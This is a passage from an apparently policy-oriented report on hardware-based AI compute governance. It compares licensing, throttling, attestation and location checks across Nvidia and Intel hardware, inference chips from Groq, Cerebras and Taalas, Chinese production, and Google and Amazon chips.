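5. The software can read a record of the installed licences. With a metered licence, it can also read a second record, which shows how long the processor has been running and gives a time count for each licensed feature.

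A remote party could use attestation to confirm that neither record had been altered. Intel had built a licence, a meter and attestation into a commercial processor, which supports CNAS's observation that companies already use hardware operating licences in some settings. But the meter counted time, in one-second steps by default, and could not show what the customer did with the feature. The documentation also lists no command specifically for withdrawing a licence, so a regulator would need licences that expire.

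### Why customers refused to pay

Many IT professionals objected as soon as Intel launched the service, seeing it as an extra charge for something already in the chip (Parisi, 2022, *New Chip Licensing Model Introduced with ‘Intel On Demand’*). TechPowerUp's *Intel Kills Pay-to-Use "Software Defined Silicon" Initiative* notes that large cloud companies had little reason to pay again for silicon they had bought in huge quantities. Intel had met the same objection in 2010, when it sold codes that unlocked extra memory and processing features on a cheap Pentium. TechRadar reports that the reaction was hostile and that Intel soon dropped the offer.

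Intel appears to have withdrawn On Demand without announcing it. It archived the public repository for the scheme's software in November 2025 and has removed most of the scheme's documents from its website, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. The later Xeon 6 processors also lack the feature, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. Both articles attribute the withdrawal to weak demand, and neither describes a security failure.

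### What carries over to AI chips

Mining was easier for Nvidia's limiter to recognize than training would be for an "inference only" chip. Ethereum's rules fixed the calculation, so a miner who changed it would have produced worthless results. AI developers can change the number format, batch size, model design and mix of jobs on a chip and still get a useful model. Mining two currencies at once helped miners get around the limiter, and a similar mixture of light training and ordinary inference was the hardest case for Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier.

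In a comment on Smith and Cutress's article, Billy Tallis contrasted the limiter with Intel's long-standing block on running certain processors above their rated speed. A chip can measure its clock speed directly, but it has to infer what a program is for. Controls on a chip's speed, connections or a named feature don't require that inference. They also provide less information about how someone uses the chip.

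A chip could instead run only approved work. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests that future licences could permit only specific model weights or approved workloads. Scher and Thiergart consider restricting chips to running or training models approved by an international authority. An approved list does not depend on detecting disguised training, but someone must approve every new program, and buyers value GPUs because they can program them freely. Scher and Thiergart expect such restrictions to be very difficult even for models that need more than 64 advanced chips, and probably infeasible for models that run on consumer hardware.

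The driver that Nvidia released by mistake exposed a different weakness, which is that a signature shows who issued software but not whether they meant to release it. Requiring a minimum version blocks a mistaken release only if the release is older than the minimum and the chip has received the new requirement. An expiring licence would force the chip to connect for renewal, when it could also receive that requirement. Without such a licence, people can keep using a single bad release for as long as the hardware lasts.

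This is also a problem for plans to add limits to chips already in use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes retrofitting existing chips with secure modules that count operations and intervene at a limit. Nvidia could not impose even a software limit on cards it had already sold, because miners needed nothing more from the company. Gamers want new drivers for new games, but a miner can run the same program on the same driver for years. Someone who runs one downloaded model is in much the same position. A company that trains new models on thousands of GPUs usually wants repairs, security fixes and support for new software, so the chipmaker has more influence over it.

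Intel's customers did need an authentic licence from Intel to activate the features, but many went without them. A government could make licences compulsory for AI chips, but buyers would still have a reason to prefer chips from makers the rule didn't cover, and the largest cloud companies can design their own.

The two schemes compare as follows on the five conditions:

| Condition | Nvidia's mining limiter | Intel On Demand |
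|---|---|---|
| Reach | Partly met: Nvidia controlled the chip, firmware and driver, but not cards already sold | Partly met: Intel controlled activation, but customers could decline the features |
| Scale | Not met: each card could mine profitably on its own | Not needed: Intel licensed processors individually |
| Measurement | Met for one fixed algorithm, until miners combined it with other work | Met for billing: the chip tracked which features were active and for how long |
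| Resistance | Not met: software alone defeated it | Unclear: the processor checked licences itself, but attackers had little to gain |
| Contact | Not met: a card never had to renew anything | Met for sales: needed once for a permanent licence and repeatedly for a metered one |

### Would a purpose-built limiter do better?

Supporters of hardware controls can fairly reply that Nvidia added its limiter in a hurry to a cheap consumer product. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a licence for AI chips that would rely on signed firmware, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and secure memory for recording used licences. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three. Petrie accepts that physical attacks could still succeed, but argues they might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of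 chips.

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, designed circuits that slow a GPU by restricting its on-chip memory. Software cannot control them. In a simulation of Nvidia's A100, cutting the L2 cache, a memory that the whole GPU shares, to one-eighth of its capacity slowed the main calculation in prefill (reading the prompt) by up to 80 percent but barely affected decoding (writing the answer). Making the same cache eight times slower to respond mainly slowed decoding instead. The chip could therefore slow the two stages separately. Training, like prefill, relies on heavy arithmetic, so a limit aimed at training would probably slow prefill too.

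These designs would have prevented some of Nvidia's failures. A miner could not have removed Ma and Forzani's circuits with a different driver, and Petrie's licences would have run out. But Ma and Forzani don't specify how the chip would decide when to slow down, a decision that depends on recognizing the workload. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that researchers still need to study how owners could bypass throttling on current chips.

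Having fewer chips to protect makes inspections easier and stronger security affordable. But a software bypass that works on every chip of the same design is no less valuable, and the owner of a more expensive chip has more to gain from it. struct (2024) compares the AI proposals to digital rights management, the technology that restricts copying of films and games, because both try to control a device in its owner's possession. Smith and Cutress had already made the same comparison about Nvidia's limiter and noted that such systems tend to fail in the long run.

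They expected more from the other half of Nvidia's plan, a line of cards made only for mining. These cards had no display outputs, so miners could not resell them to gamers, and no driver could restore the missing parts. This let Nvidia separate miners from gamers without detecting what either was running.

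## Specialized inference chips from Groq, Cerebras and Taalas

Like Nvidia's mining cards, specialized inference chips have a physical design that limits what buyers can do with them, although here the limits are a side effect of designing for speed. The chips keep a model's weights on the processor itself instead of in separate memory chips, which lets them generate answers much faster than a GPU but makes most of them poor at training. Groq, Cerebras and Taalas each do this differently, with different consequences for attestation, metering and location checks.

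### Weights stored on the processor

Reading weights from HBM slows a GPU serving one user. Keeping the weights in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor, removes most of that delay. According to Nvidia, each of Groq's current chips reads its SRAM at 150 trillion bytes per second. That is about 45 times the H100's memory bandwidth.

The drawback of SRAM is its low capacity. A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors per bit, so storing an 8-bit weight takes 48 transistors. Groq's first chip had 230 megabytes of SRAM. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, so it would need 305 of these chips but would fit on a single H100.

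| Chip | Memory for weights | Chips needed for 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 gigabytes of HBM | 1 |
| Groq's first chip | 230 megabytes of SRAM | 305 |
| Groq 3 | 500 megabytes of SRAM | 140 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | 44 gigabytes of SRAM | 2 |
| Taalas HC1 | 8 billion built-in weights | 9 |
| Taalas HC2 (planned) | 20 billion built-in weights | 4 |

These are minimums, because conversation data also needs memory. The Taalas chips also use fewer than 8 bits per weight.

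Groq's hardware therefore meets the scale condition better than GPUs do. Ten stolen Groq 3 chips could store a model of only about 5 billion parameters, while ten stolen H100s could run ten copies of the larger model. A useful Groq system fills much of a rack and sits in a data center, where inspectors could find it. Taalas's chips are the exception, because nine of them would fit in one server that draws about 2,500 watts, which an ordinary office could supply.

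### Groq's chips beside Nvidia's GPUs

Groq calls its chip a language processing unit, or LPU. StorageReview (2026) explains that the LPU has none of the circuits a GPU uses to schedule operations while a program runs. A compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip, schedules them all beforehand.

Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 in a non-exclusive deal, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data* (2026). Most of Groq's engineers moved to Nvidia, but ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia still buys the current chips from Groq while developing its own. Nvidia could add its GPUs' security features to its own LPUs. The licence also lets Groq offer the design to other companies.

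The current product, the Groq 3 LPX, is a rack of 256 LPUs that works alongside racks of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. In August 2026, Nvidia announced that the LPX was in full production and Nebius was the first cloud company to adopt it. In a test with Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters, the system produced 3,400 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context.

The GPUs process the prompt. While the system generates the answer, they also compute attention, the part of each layer that draws on earlier tokens, and the LPUs do most of the rest. Data therefore crosses between the GPUs and the LPUs many times for each token. It passes through an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, because the LPUs, unlike the GPUs, run on a fixed schedule.

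A signed report from the GPUs would cover only part of this system, so a verifier would also need evidence about the LPUs, the FPGA's configuration and the server processors. ServeTheHome's account of Nvidia's August talk describes the LPU's memory, scheduling, network and power supply in detail, but doesn't mention a root of trust, secure boot or attestation. Nvidia may have documented them elsewhere, but a regulator should not assume that the LPU has the H100's protections just because Nvidia sells both.

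Other parts of the rack could supply some of the evidence. According to StorageReview, each tray of 16 LPUs has a host processor and one of two Nvidia network devices. One of these devices, the BlueField-4, can run security functions separately from the host. It might be able to sign a report on the tray's software or answer a location challenge. But its reply would establish only its own location and state, unless each LPU could also prove its identity to the BlueField-4.

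Encrypting the traffic between GPUs and LPUs could slow inference considerably. At 3,400 tokens per second, each token takes an average of 0.29 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid found that protection adds about 12 microseconds to each command a processor sends to a GPU. A similar delay on the GPU–LPU link would add about 4 percent to the time per token if it occurred once per token. If it occurred at every layer of a 60-layer model, each token would take more than three times as long. Hardware designed for the purpose could be much faster, but Nvidia would have to build it.

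Storing weights in SRAM also has a security advantage. The Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop attacks each used a device placed between a server processor and its memory modules. An LPU reads its weights inside the chip, so such a device has no exposed memory connection to intercept. A root of trust on the LPU could therefore resist the cheapest known physical attacks. The host processor and anything stored in the rack's 12 terabytes of ordinary DDR5 memory would remain exposed.

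### Checking work that follows a fixed schedule

The LPU's fixed schedule could make it much easier to check a claimed result by repeating the calculation. GPUs often add the same numbers in a different order between runs, and the order affects rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, each 4 is lost to rounding and the answer is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the answer is 1,010. A model performs billions of such additions, so an inspector who reruns a GPU's work usually has to accept a near match, and a dishonest operator can exploit that tolerance.

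On an LPU, the compiler fixes the order of operations. A second set of LPUs with the same compiled program, weights and input should therefore produce exactly the same bits, and an inspector could compare short fingerprints of the two results. The operator would also have to record the random numbers the system used to choose each token. This method covers only part of the work in Nvidia's combined GPU and LPU system, because the GPUs still handle the prompt and the attention calculations. An inspector could check the LPUs' work exactly if the operator saved the data the GPUs sent them, but would need another method to check the GPUs' work.

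Metering would also be simpler. The compiled program determines how many operations each pass through the model takes, so a meter would only have to identify the program and count the passes. Each pass also takes a known time. If a pass took 0.3 milliseconds, a system running them back to back could complete 288 million in a day. An operator who declared 200 million would have to explain what the system did for the other 7 hours and 20 minutes.

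The operator could say the chips were idle, and a power meter could help test that explanation. Nvidia can predict the LPUs' power use well enough to request current from the power regulators before the chips need it, which reduces sudden voltage drops by 60 percent. Kimpson and colleagues' energy method left room for hidden work on the A100 partly because the operator controlled many things that affect its power use. A chip with a published schedule should leave less room for hidden work, although its power use would still vary with the numbers it multiplies. Researchers would need to test this on a real rack.

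These methods would need rules written for this kind of hardware, because two common ways of distinguishing training from inference do not work well on LPUs.

Heavy traffic between GPUs suggests training, but LPUs exchange data constantly during inference too, because even a modest model spans more than a hundred of them. Scher and Thiergart's example limit of 128 chips per group would block ordinary inference, since 128 Groq 3 chips have 64 gigabytes of SRAM, too little for the 70-billion-parameter model.

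The limit would also be unnecessary for LPUs, because their small memory already makes them impractical for large training runs. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight to store the weights, their adjustments and running averages of past adjustments. A model with 70 billion weights would need 1.12 terabytes, which would fill the SRAM of 2,240 Groq 3 chips in almost nine racks, before counting intermediate results. Fourteen H100s have the same memory capacity. The DDR5 memory in one rack could hold the data, but it is far slower than SRAM.

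### Cerebras's wafer-sized processor

Chipmakers usually cut each silicon wafer into dozens of chips, but Cerebras makes one processor from almost the whole wafer. Cerebras (2026) gives the processor's area as 46,225 square millimeters, about 57 times that of an H100.

ServeTheHome reports that the current version, the WSE-3 Turbo, has the same 44 gigabytes of SRAM as the WSE-3 but about twice the memory bandwidth. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the increase comes from running the same design at twice the clock speed, with more power and better cooling. Cerebras sells the processor in the CS-4, a three-wafer system described in The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*.

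Any rule that counts chips would badly underestimate Cerebras's wafer-scale processors, because 128 of them contain as much silicon as about 7,300 H100s. A chip limit low enough to prevent a Groq system from running a medium-sized model would still let a Cerebras customer build a very large cluster. A limit based on arithmetic speed or memory would work better for both.

The distinction matters because Cerebras's wafer, unlike an LPU, can also train large models. During training, an external store called MemoryX sends weights to the wafer and receives the adjustments. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, lists versions of MemoryX for the previous system, the CS-3, with up to 1,200 terabytes of DRAM and flash memory.

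An inspector might be able to recognize this kind of training from the traffic on the wafer's network connection. On the CS-3, the connection carries up to 150 gigabytes per second, so sending all 70 gigabytes of the example model takes almost half a second. A system that fetched the weights again for every token could write only about two tokens per second for one user. Fast inference therefore requires the weights to stay on the wafers, which then exchange only intermediate results, around 16 kilobytes per token for a typical model of this size. This kind of training would repeatedly send many gigabytes of weights in and adjustments out.

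Network taps, one of Baker and colleagues' six layers, could measure this difference without any new feature on the processor. They would miss the training of small models, because a single wafer could hold everything needed to train one. At 16 bytes per weight, the limit is about 2.7 billion parameters, and lower once intermediate results take up some of the memory.

Location checks also matter less for hardware this large. A WSE-3 draws about 27 kilowatts and needs specialized cooling, so a smuggler could not run one discreetly in an office. OpenAI has agreed to deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems, according to Converge Digest. At 27 kilowatts each, that is at most about 28,000 wafers, few enough for inspectors to count by hand.

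Cerebras has few large customers, which gives governments another way to apply conditions. Futurum's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* reports that 86 percent of its 2025 revenue came from two related organizations in the United Arab Emirates, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the technology company G42. Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO* notes that the company needed a US export licence to sell its older CS-2 systems there. Officials could attach inspection or reporting duties to such a licence. The customer base is now growing, and *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (Martin, 2026) lists deals with Oracle, Gimlet Labs and General Compute.

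Attestation becomes harder when chips from several companies produce one answer. Cerebras's CS-4 can generate an answer after AMD's Helios system or Amazon's Trainium chips have processed the prompt, according to Futurum's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip by Doubling Power*. A verifier would then need to trust signing keys from two manufacturers and check that both attestation reports relate to the same request. No single company could control all the certificates, as Nvidia does for its GPUs.

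### Models built into the circuit

Taalas, a Toronto startup founded in 2023, builds a model's weights into the chip. Most of the weights are in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory fixes permanently when it makes the chip's metal layers. The chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, told The Next Platform that one transistor can store a 4-bit weight and perform the multiplication (*Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, 2026). SRAM would need 24 transistors just to store the weight.

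The factory changes only two metal layers to produce a chip for a different model, and Taalas says it can turn new weights into working cards in two months. A smaller area of SRAM holds conversation data and optional adjustments to the model.

Taalas's first chip, the HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. According to Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI*, it generates 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. The chip stores most weights in 3 or 6 bits, which somewhat lowers answer quality. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) describes the HC1 as a test chip, so this technology is much less established than Groq's or Cerebras's.

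박 (2026) reported in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* that AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on November 17, 2026, for about $2.9 billion. AMD (2026) plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs.

Building the model into the chip solves a problem shared by every mechanism so far, that of establishing which model the hardware is running. An HC1 can run only versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so identifying the chip identifies the base model. An inspector who had approved one batch of chips might be able to check another by comparing the two metal layers that differ between models.

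The factory order would be a natural point for control because the designer must give the foundry a finished layout weeks before the first chip exists. A government could require safety tests before the foundry accepts the order. The cost would be small compared with training. A Taalas executive told The Next Platform that training a model costs about 100 times as much as customizing the chips for it.

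The chip's behavior could still change after approval, because the HC1 accepts low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model without replacing it. Users could load one to specialize the model in, say, legal writing, but similar adapters can remove a model's trained refusal to help with dangerous requests. To prevent that, a regulator would need the chip to accept only signed adapters, which again requires a root of trust. Neither Bajic's announcement nor The Next Platform's article describes a root of trust, secure boot or attestation.

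Giving each HC1 a unique key would take some extra circuitry. Every chip made from the same masks has the same ROM contents, so the ROM cannot hold the key. The designer would have to add microscopic fuses, which the factory can set individually, or use tiny random differences between chips as an identifier. Without a unique key, an HC1 could not sign a location challenge or prove that a licence was meant for it.

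Control over a built-in model also becomes much weaker after the chip is sold. If a cloud company discovers that a model helps people make weapons, it can delete the model from its GPUs the same day. The maker of a chip with a built-in model could offer buyers a corrective adapter or a filter, but could not change the weights or make anyone install the correction. The model would also work without a download, an account or a connection for as long as the hardware lasted. Petrie's allowance blocks could make such a chip expire, but only if the designer included them before manufacturing. Without them, a government that discovered the problem later would have to find and collect the cards.

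The models will at least become outdated. Llama 3.1 8B was already old when Taalas announced the HC1, and heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* notes that a compressed version runs, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer. Withholding the chip would therefore make this model slower to use but would not keep anyone from using it.

But faster inference can make a model more capable. Ord gives the example of using 10,000 times as much inference, which would turn a 1,000-token answer into 10 million tokens. One HC1 could generate them in about ten minutes while drawing roughly 200 watts. This would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is insignificant for any meter designed around training. An 8-billion-parameter model may not be able to make good use of so much text, but a more capable model built into the chip might.

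### Foundries, memory and packaging

Jon Peddie Research (2026) counts 154 suppliers with 295 AI processor products, including small chips for cars and sensors. A regulator could not easily negotiate security features with every supplier. Manufacturing is much more concentrated, but the new designs do not all depend on the same manufacturing stages.

Data-center GPU production has three bottlenecks. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are the main manufacturers of the most advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the HBM through thousands of very short connections, and TSMC does most of this packaging for AI chips.

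| Chip | Foundry and process | Uses HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Groq's first chip | GlobalFoundries, 14 nanometers | No |
| Groq 3 | Samsung, 4 nanometers (as Groq announced for its next generation in 2023) | No |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | TSMC, 5 nanometers | No |
| Taalas HC1 | TSMC, 6 nanometers | No |
| Etched's first chip | TSMC, 4 nanometers | Yes |

A smaller number in the process name generally indicates a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area.

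Groq, Cerebras and Taalas therefore avoid the HBM bottleneck, and Groq and Taalas also avoid the packaging that goes with it. Cerebras needs unusual manufacturing steps that it developed with TSMC, its only supplier, so a regulator could still reach Cerebras through TSMC. But tracking AI chips by following HBM shipments, though it would work well for Nvidia's GPUs, would miss all three companies' chips.

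Other startups have kept more of the standard supply chain. Huxiu's *GPU帝国松动* (2026), a Chinese overview of inference chips, reports that Etched combines HBM with SRAM in a chip designed only for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Etched had $1 billion in orders and planned to make its first delivery in the summer. SambaNova's SN50 uses SRAM, HBM and a third, larger memory, and Intel plans to pair it with GPUs that process the prompts. D-Matrix builds multipliers into the memory cells of its Corsair chip and adds slower off-chip memory for larger jobs. Martin reports that d-Matrix was increasing production in June for cloud companies and AI developers.

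Designing this kind of chip may soon require fewer people. Taalas developed the HC1 with about two dozen employees and $30 million. Wallstreetcn's *失业小哥7000行代码，复刻了AMD重金收购的AI芯片！* (2026) describes an unemployed engineer who studied Taalas's patents and wrote a 7,000-line program that turns a model into a circuit layout. He has not built a chip and was asking for a cheap way to manufacture one. If design becomes this easy, the foundry will be the main place where a government can still impose conditions.

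The foundry is a weaker control point when an older process is good enough. GlobalFoundries made Groq's first chip on a 14-nanometer process, which is several generations behind the leading edge and which more companies can manufacture. Each chip is weak on its own, but someone with enough of them can run a large model quickly. Ansari estimates that control over the manufacture of the most advanced processors could erode from about 2032. Control over specialized inference chips could erode sooner.

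### Production in China

China already produces AI chips outside the reach of any US rule on chip design. A US law can require Nvidia to put a location check in the chips it exports, but Huawei and Cambricon design their chips in China and sell them mainly to Chinese customers. The United States can slow these companies down by restricting chipmaking equipment, memory and access to foreign foundries, but it cannot make them include a root of trust that an American regulator would accept.

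Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei produced about 600,000 of its 910C chips and 200,000 of its older 910B chips in 2025. Together they had about as much computing power as 530,000 H100s, up from 180,000 the year before. Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its Siyuan 590 chips, equivalent to roughly 29,000 H100s, and was aiming for 500,000 chips of all kinds in 2026.

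The combined total for 2025 was less than 6 percent of the computing power sold worldwide by the companies that Epoch AI tracks, which sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents. That gap may be tolerable for an agreement on the largest training runs, if inspectors can rule out a secret concentration of the chips. It is less reassuring for inference, because a single Siyuan 590 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and can hold the 70-billion-parameter model.

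Foreign suppliers still affected these figures considerably. Huawei's past production relied on processor dies (pieces of silicon) from TSMC and on imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes Cambricon's chips on a process broadly comparable to TSMC's 7-nanometer generation, but the chips also need HBM. Restrictions on memory can therefore limit Chinese output even where China can make the processors itself.

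Chips with built-in models could weaken that restriction. The HC1 uses TSMC's 6-nanometer process, a refinement of the 7-nanometer generation that SMIC can roughly match, and it needs neither HBM nor advanced packaging. A Chinese company might therefore be able to produce a similar chip with domestic suppliers. It would have to manufacture a very large chip with acceptably few defects and order new chips for every new model. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so it would not need a foreign developer's permission to put one on a chip.

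## Google's and Amazon's own AI chips

Google and Amazon design AI chips mainly for their own data centers. Google's is the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and Amazon's main one is Trainium. The company that designs the chip therefore often owns and runs it too, so a regulator can deal with one company instead of several. But Nvidia's attestation is a useful check on a cloud company partly because Nvidia is a separate company, and that separation is lost when the cloud company designs the chip itself.

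### Who designs and owns AI computing power

The usual unit for comparing AI chips is the H100-equivalent, a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. By this measure, a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs count as about 2.3 million H100s. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives these figures for the last quarter of 2025:

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
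| Nvidia | 2.96 million | 65.5 percent |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6 percent |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0 percent |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9 percent |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9 percent |

Figures like these are uncertain. Most of the 90 percent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two, and the Trainium estimates are the weakest. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it makes, so Epoch AI estimates the number from Broadcom's revenue and an estimate of what each chip costs to produce. Broadcom handles the TPU's physical design and places the orders with TSMC. A regulator with legal powers could get a more accurate count by comparing Google's declared numbers with Broadcom's and TSMC's records.

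The hyperscalers Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which run the largest data centers, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs made up almost 4 million of these, with an uncertainty interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world total, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad.

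These rough estimates can identify the largest owners but cannot rule out a hidden project. The example training run of 10²⁶ operations needed about 32,000 H100-class chips for 90 days, equivalent to less than 1 percent of Google's TPUs. The interval around Google's total spans more than 40 times that many chips. A regulator would need a register of individual chips to rule out a hidden project.

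AI developers often use chips they don't own, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 (interval 1.3 to 2.2 million), Google DeepMind 1.6 million (1.0 to 2.5 million) and Anthropic 1.2 million (0.8 to 1.7 million). OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and inference that year. A regulator can ask a cloud company for its records when a developer rents chips, but has no separate company to ask when Google DeepMind runs a Google model on Google's TPUs.

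Nvidia's share of inference is harder to establish. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, wrote in June that Nvidia's dominance was extending from training further into inference. But ownership data do not show how much the chips are used for each. Epoch AI also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. It says its conversion to H100-equivalents is most accurate for training, because inference often depends more on memory bandwidth.

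The market now has a strong second chip designer but is not fragmenting much. Nvidia and Google supplied 87 percent of the computing power in the table, and the largest owners' share has been growing. Rules binding four American companies would have covered about 97 percent of those shipments, so the reach condition holds much better here than for the many startups that design inference chips.

### TPUs in other companies' data centers

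Google used to rent out its TPUs only from its own data centers. In July 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) described them as starting to become a commercial hardware business. *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* (정, 2026) reports that Google now sells TPUs directly for use in customers' data centers and also sells through a joint venture with the investment company Blackstone. The same article cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of $84 billion in direct TPU sales in 2027.

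Google's TPU customers include its competitors. Meta uses TPUs to run AI models in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* in October that OpenAI plans to buy them. Anthropic has committed $161.2 billion to five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom and $114.5 billion to Google Cloud, although it does not say in its filing how much of the Google Cloud sum is for TPUs. It may spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU computing from 2028 to 2031.

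Oracle will offer Google's eighth-generation TPUs in its own cloud from 2027. This generation has separate chips for training (the 8t) and inference (the 8i), so sales records could give a regulator a rough idea of how much of a customer's fleet is meant for training. But a chip's name only indicates what Google designed it for. Before exempting the 8i from a rule on training, a regulator would have to test how well it trains, because enough chips that are mediocre at training can still train a large model.

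Outside developers also use Amazon's chips, which stay in Amazon's data centers. About 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running for Anthropic by October 2025, and Amazon has agreed to supply OpenAI with two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). The next version, Trainium4, will support Nvidia's connection technology, so one cluster can contain both companies' chips.

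Google tracks its own AI chips and other companies' chips in its data centers, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Google did not respond to Reuters, and its method is not public. Tracking is fairly easy inside Google's own buildings, where it controls the network, physical access and the staff. Tracking a TPU in someone else's data center would require something closer to the signed and timed reply proposed for Nvidia's GPUs.

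The Chip Security Act would probably cover exported TPUs. A seventh-generation TPU is 2.3 times as fast as an H100, which gives it an export rating of about 36,000, well above the main limit of 4,800. But the Act's June 2026 text would accept periodic company statements instead of location checks. Google could use its existing tracking to support these statements for its data centers abroad. The statements would be cheap to produce and probably accurate, but all the evidence would come from the company being inspected.

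### Titan, Nitro and Caliptra

Google and Amazon both have roots of trust in their servers. Google's Titan security chip, announced in 2017, sits between a server's main processor and the memory that holds its startup firmware. When the server powers on, Titan checks the firmware's signature before it lets the rest of the machine start. Each Titan also has a unique key that Google records when the chip is made, so a server can prove its identity to Google's other systems.

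Amazon's equivalent is Nitro, which moves networking, storage and security from the main processor to separate cards. A security chip on the motherboard controls changes to the firmware, and the design gives Amazon's staff no way to log in to a customer's running server. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. Amazon also offers Nitro Enclaves, isolated environments that can produce signed attestation reports.

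Both systems were built around the server, so they don't by themselves show what an AI chip inside it is doing. They are also mostly unavailable to people who use AI models through these companies. Ansari found that customers who send requests to models through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI can't verify that a request ran in a trusted execution environment, although the technology exists at lower levels of both companies' clouds. Ansari attributes this gap to product decisions and thinks the companies could close it in two to three years if a regulator required it.

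AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced Caliptra in 2022 to give many chips the same root of trust. Chipmakers can build it into a processor or accelerator, where it measures the firmware that the chip loads and signs the result. Its circuit design and code are open source. Amazon was not a founder. The four founders design most of the world's AI computing power, so their backing is a good sign for adoption, but a regulator would still have to find out which of their chips contain Caliptra and which version.

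### Private cloud services from Apple and Google

Apple and Google already use attestation on hardware they control to reassure ordinary users. Both offer AI features too demanding to run on a phone, and both promise that nobody at the company can read the data a phone sends to the cloud.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024. It runs on servers with Apple's own processors, and it works as follows:

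1. Apple publishes each version of the server software and records its fingerprint in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
2. Before sending a request, the phone obtains signed reports from the servers that might handle it.
3. The phone compares the software fingerprint in each report with the log.
4. It encrypts the request so that only servers with a matching fingerprint can read it.
5. The server deletes the data once it has answered.

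The public log makes this much stronger than a private promise. To run software that copied users' requests, Apple would have to either publish that software where researchers could find it or falsify the reports. Researchers can run the published software in a virtual version of the server on a Mac, and Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, praised the design when Apple announced it but pointed out that users would still have to trust Apple's hardware. Researchers can't use the virtual server to check that hardware, because it doesn't contain the real chips.

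Apple has taken some steps to address this. It photographs server components in high resolution during manufacturing and checks the machines again when they reach the data center, while an outside observer watches. It issues certificates for the servers' keys only after these checks.

Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on TPUs. The server processors use AMD's trusted execution environment, and the phone checks an attestation report before it sends any data. NCC Group examined the system for Google between April and September 2025 and found that the timing of messages could in some circumstances reveal which user had sent a request. Google considered this risk low because many people use the service at once. NCC Group also found three flaws in the attestation software that could have let an attacker disrupt the service.

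Overall, NCC Group concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposing users' data, unless Google as a whole organization decided to expose it. That is a reasonable standard for someone asking a phone to summarize a recording, but a regulator needs to guard against that kind of decision.

Google also owns the servers, so it could use physical attacks such as DDRop on their AMD processors.

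### When the operator signs its own reports

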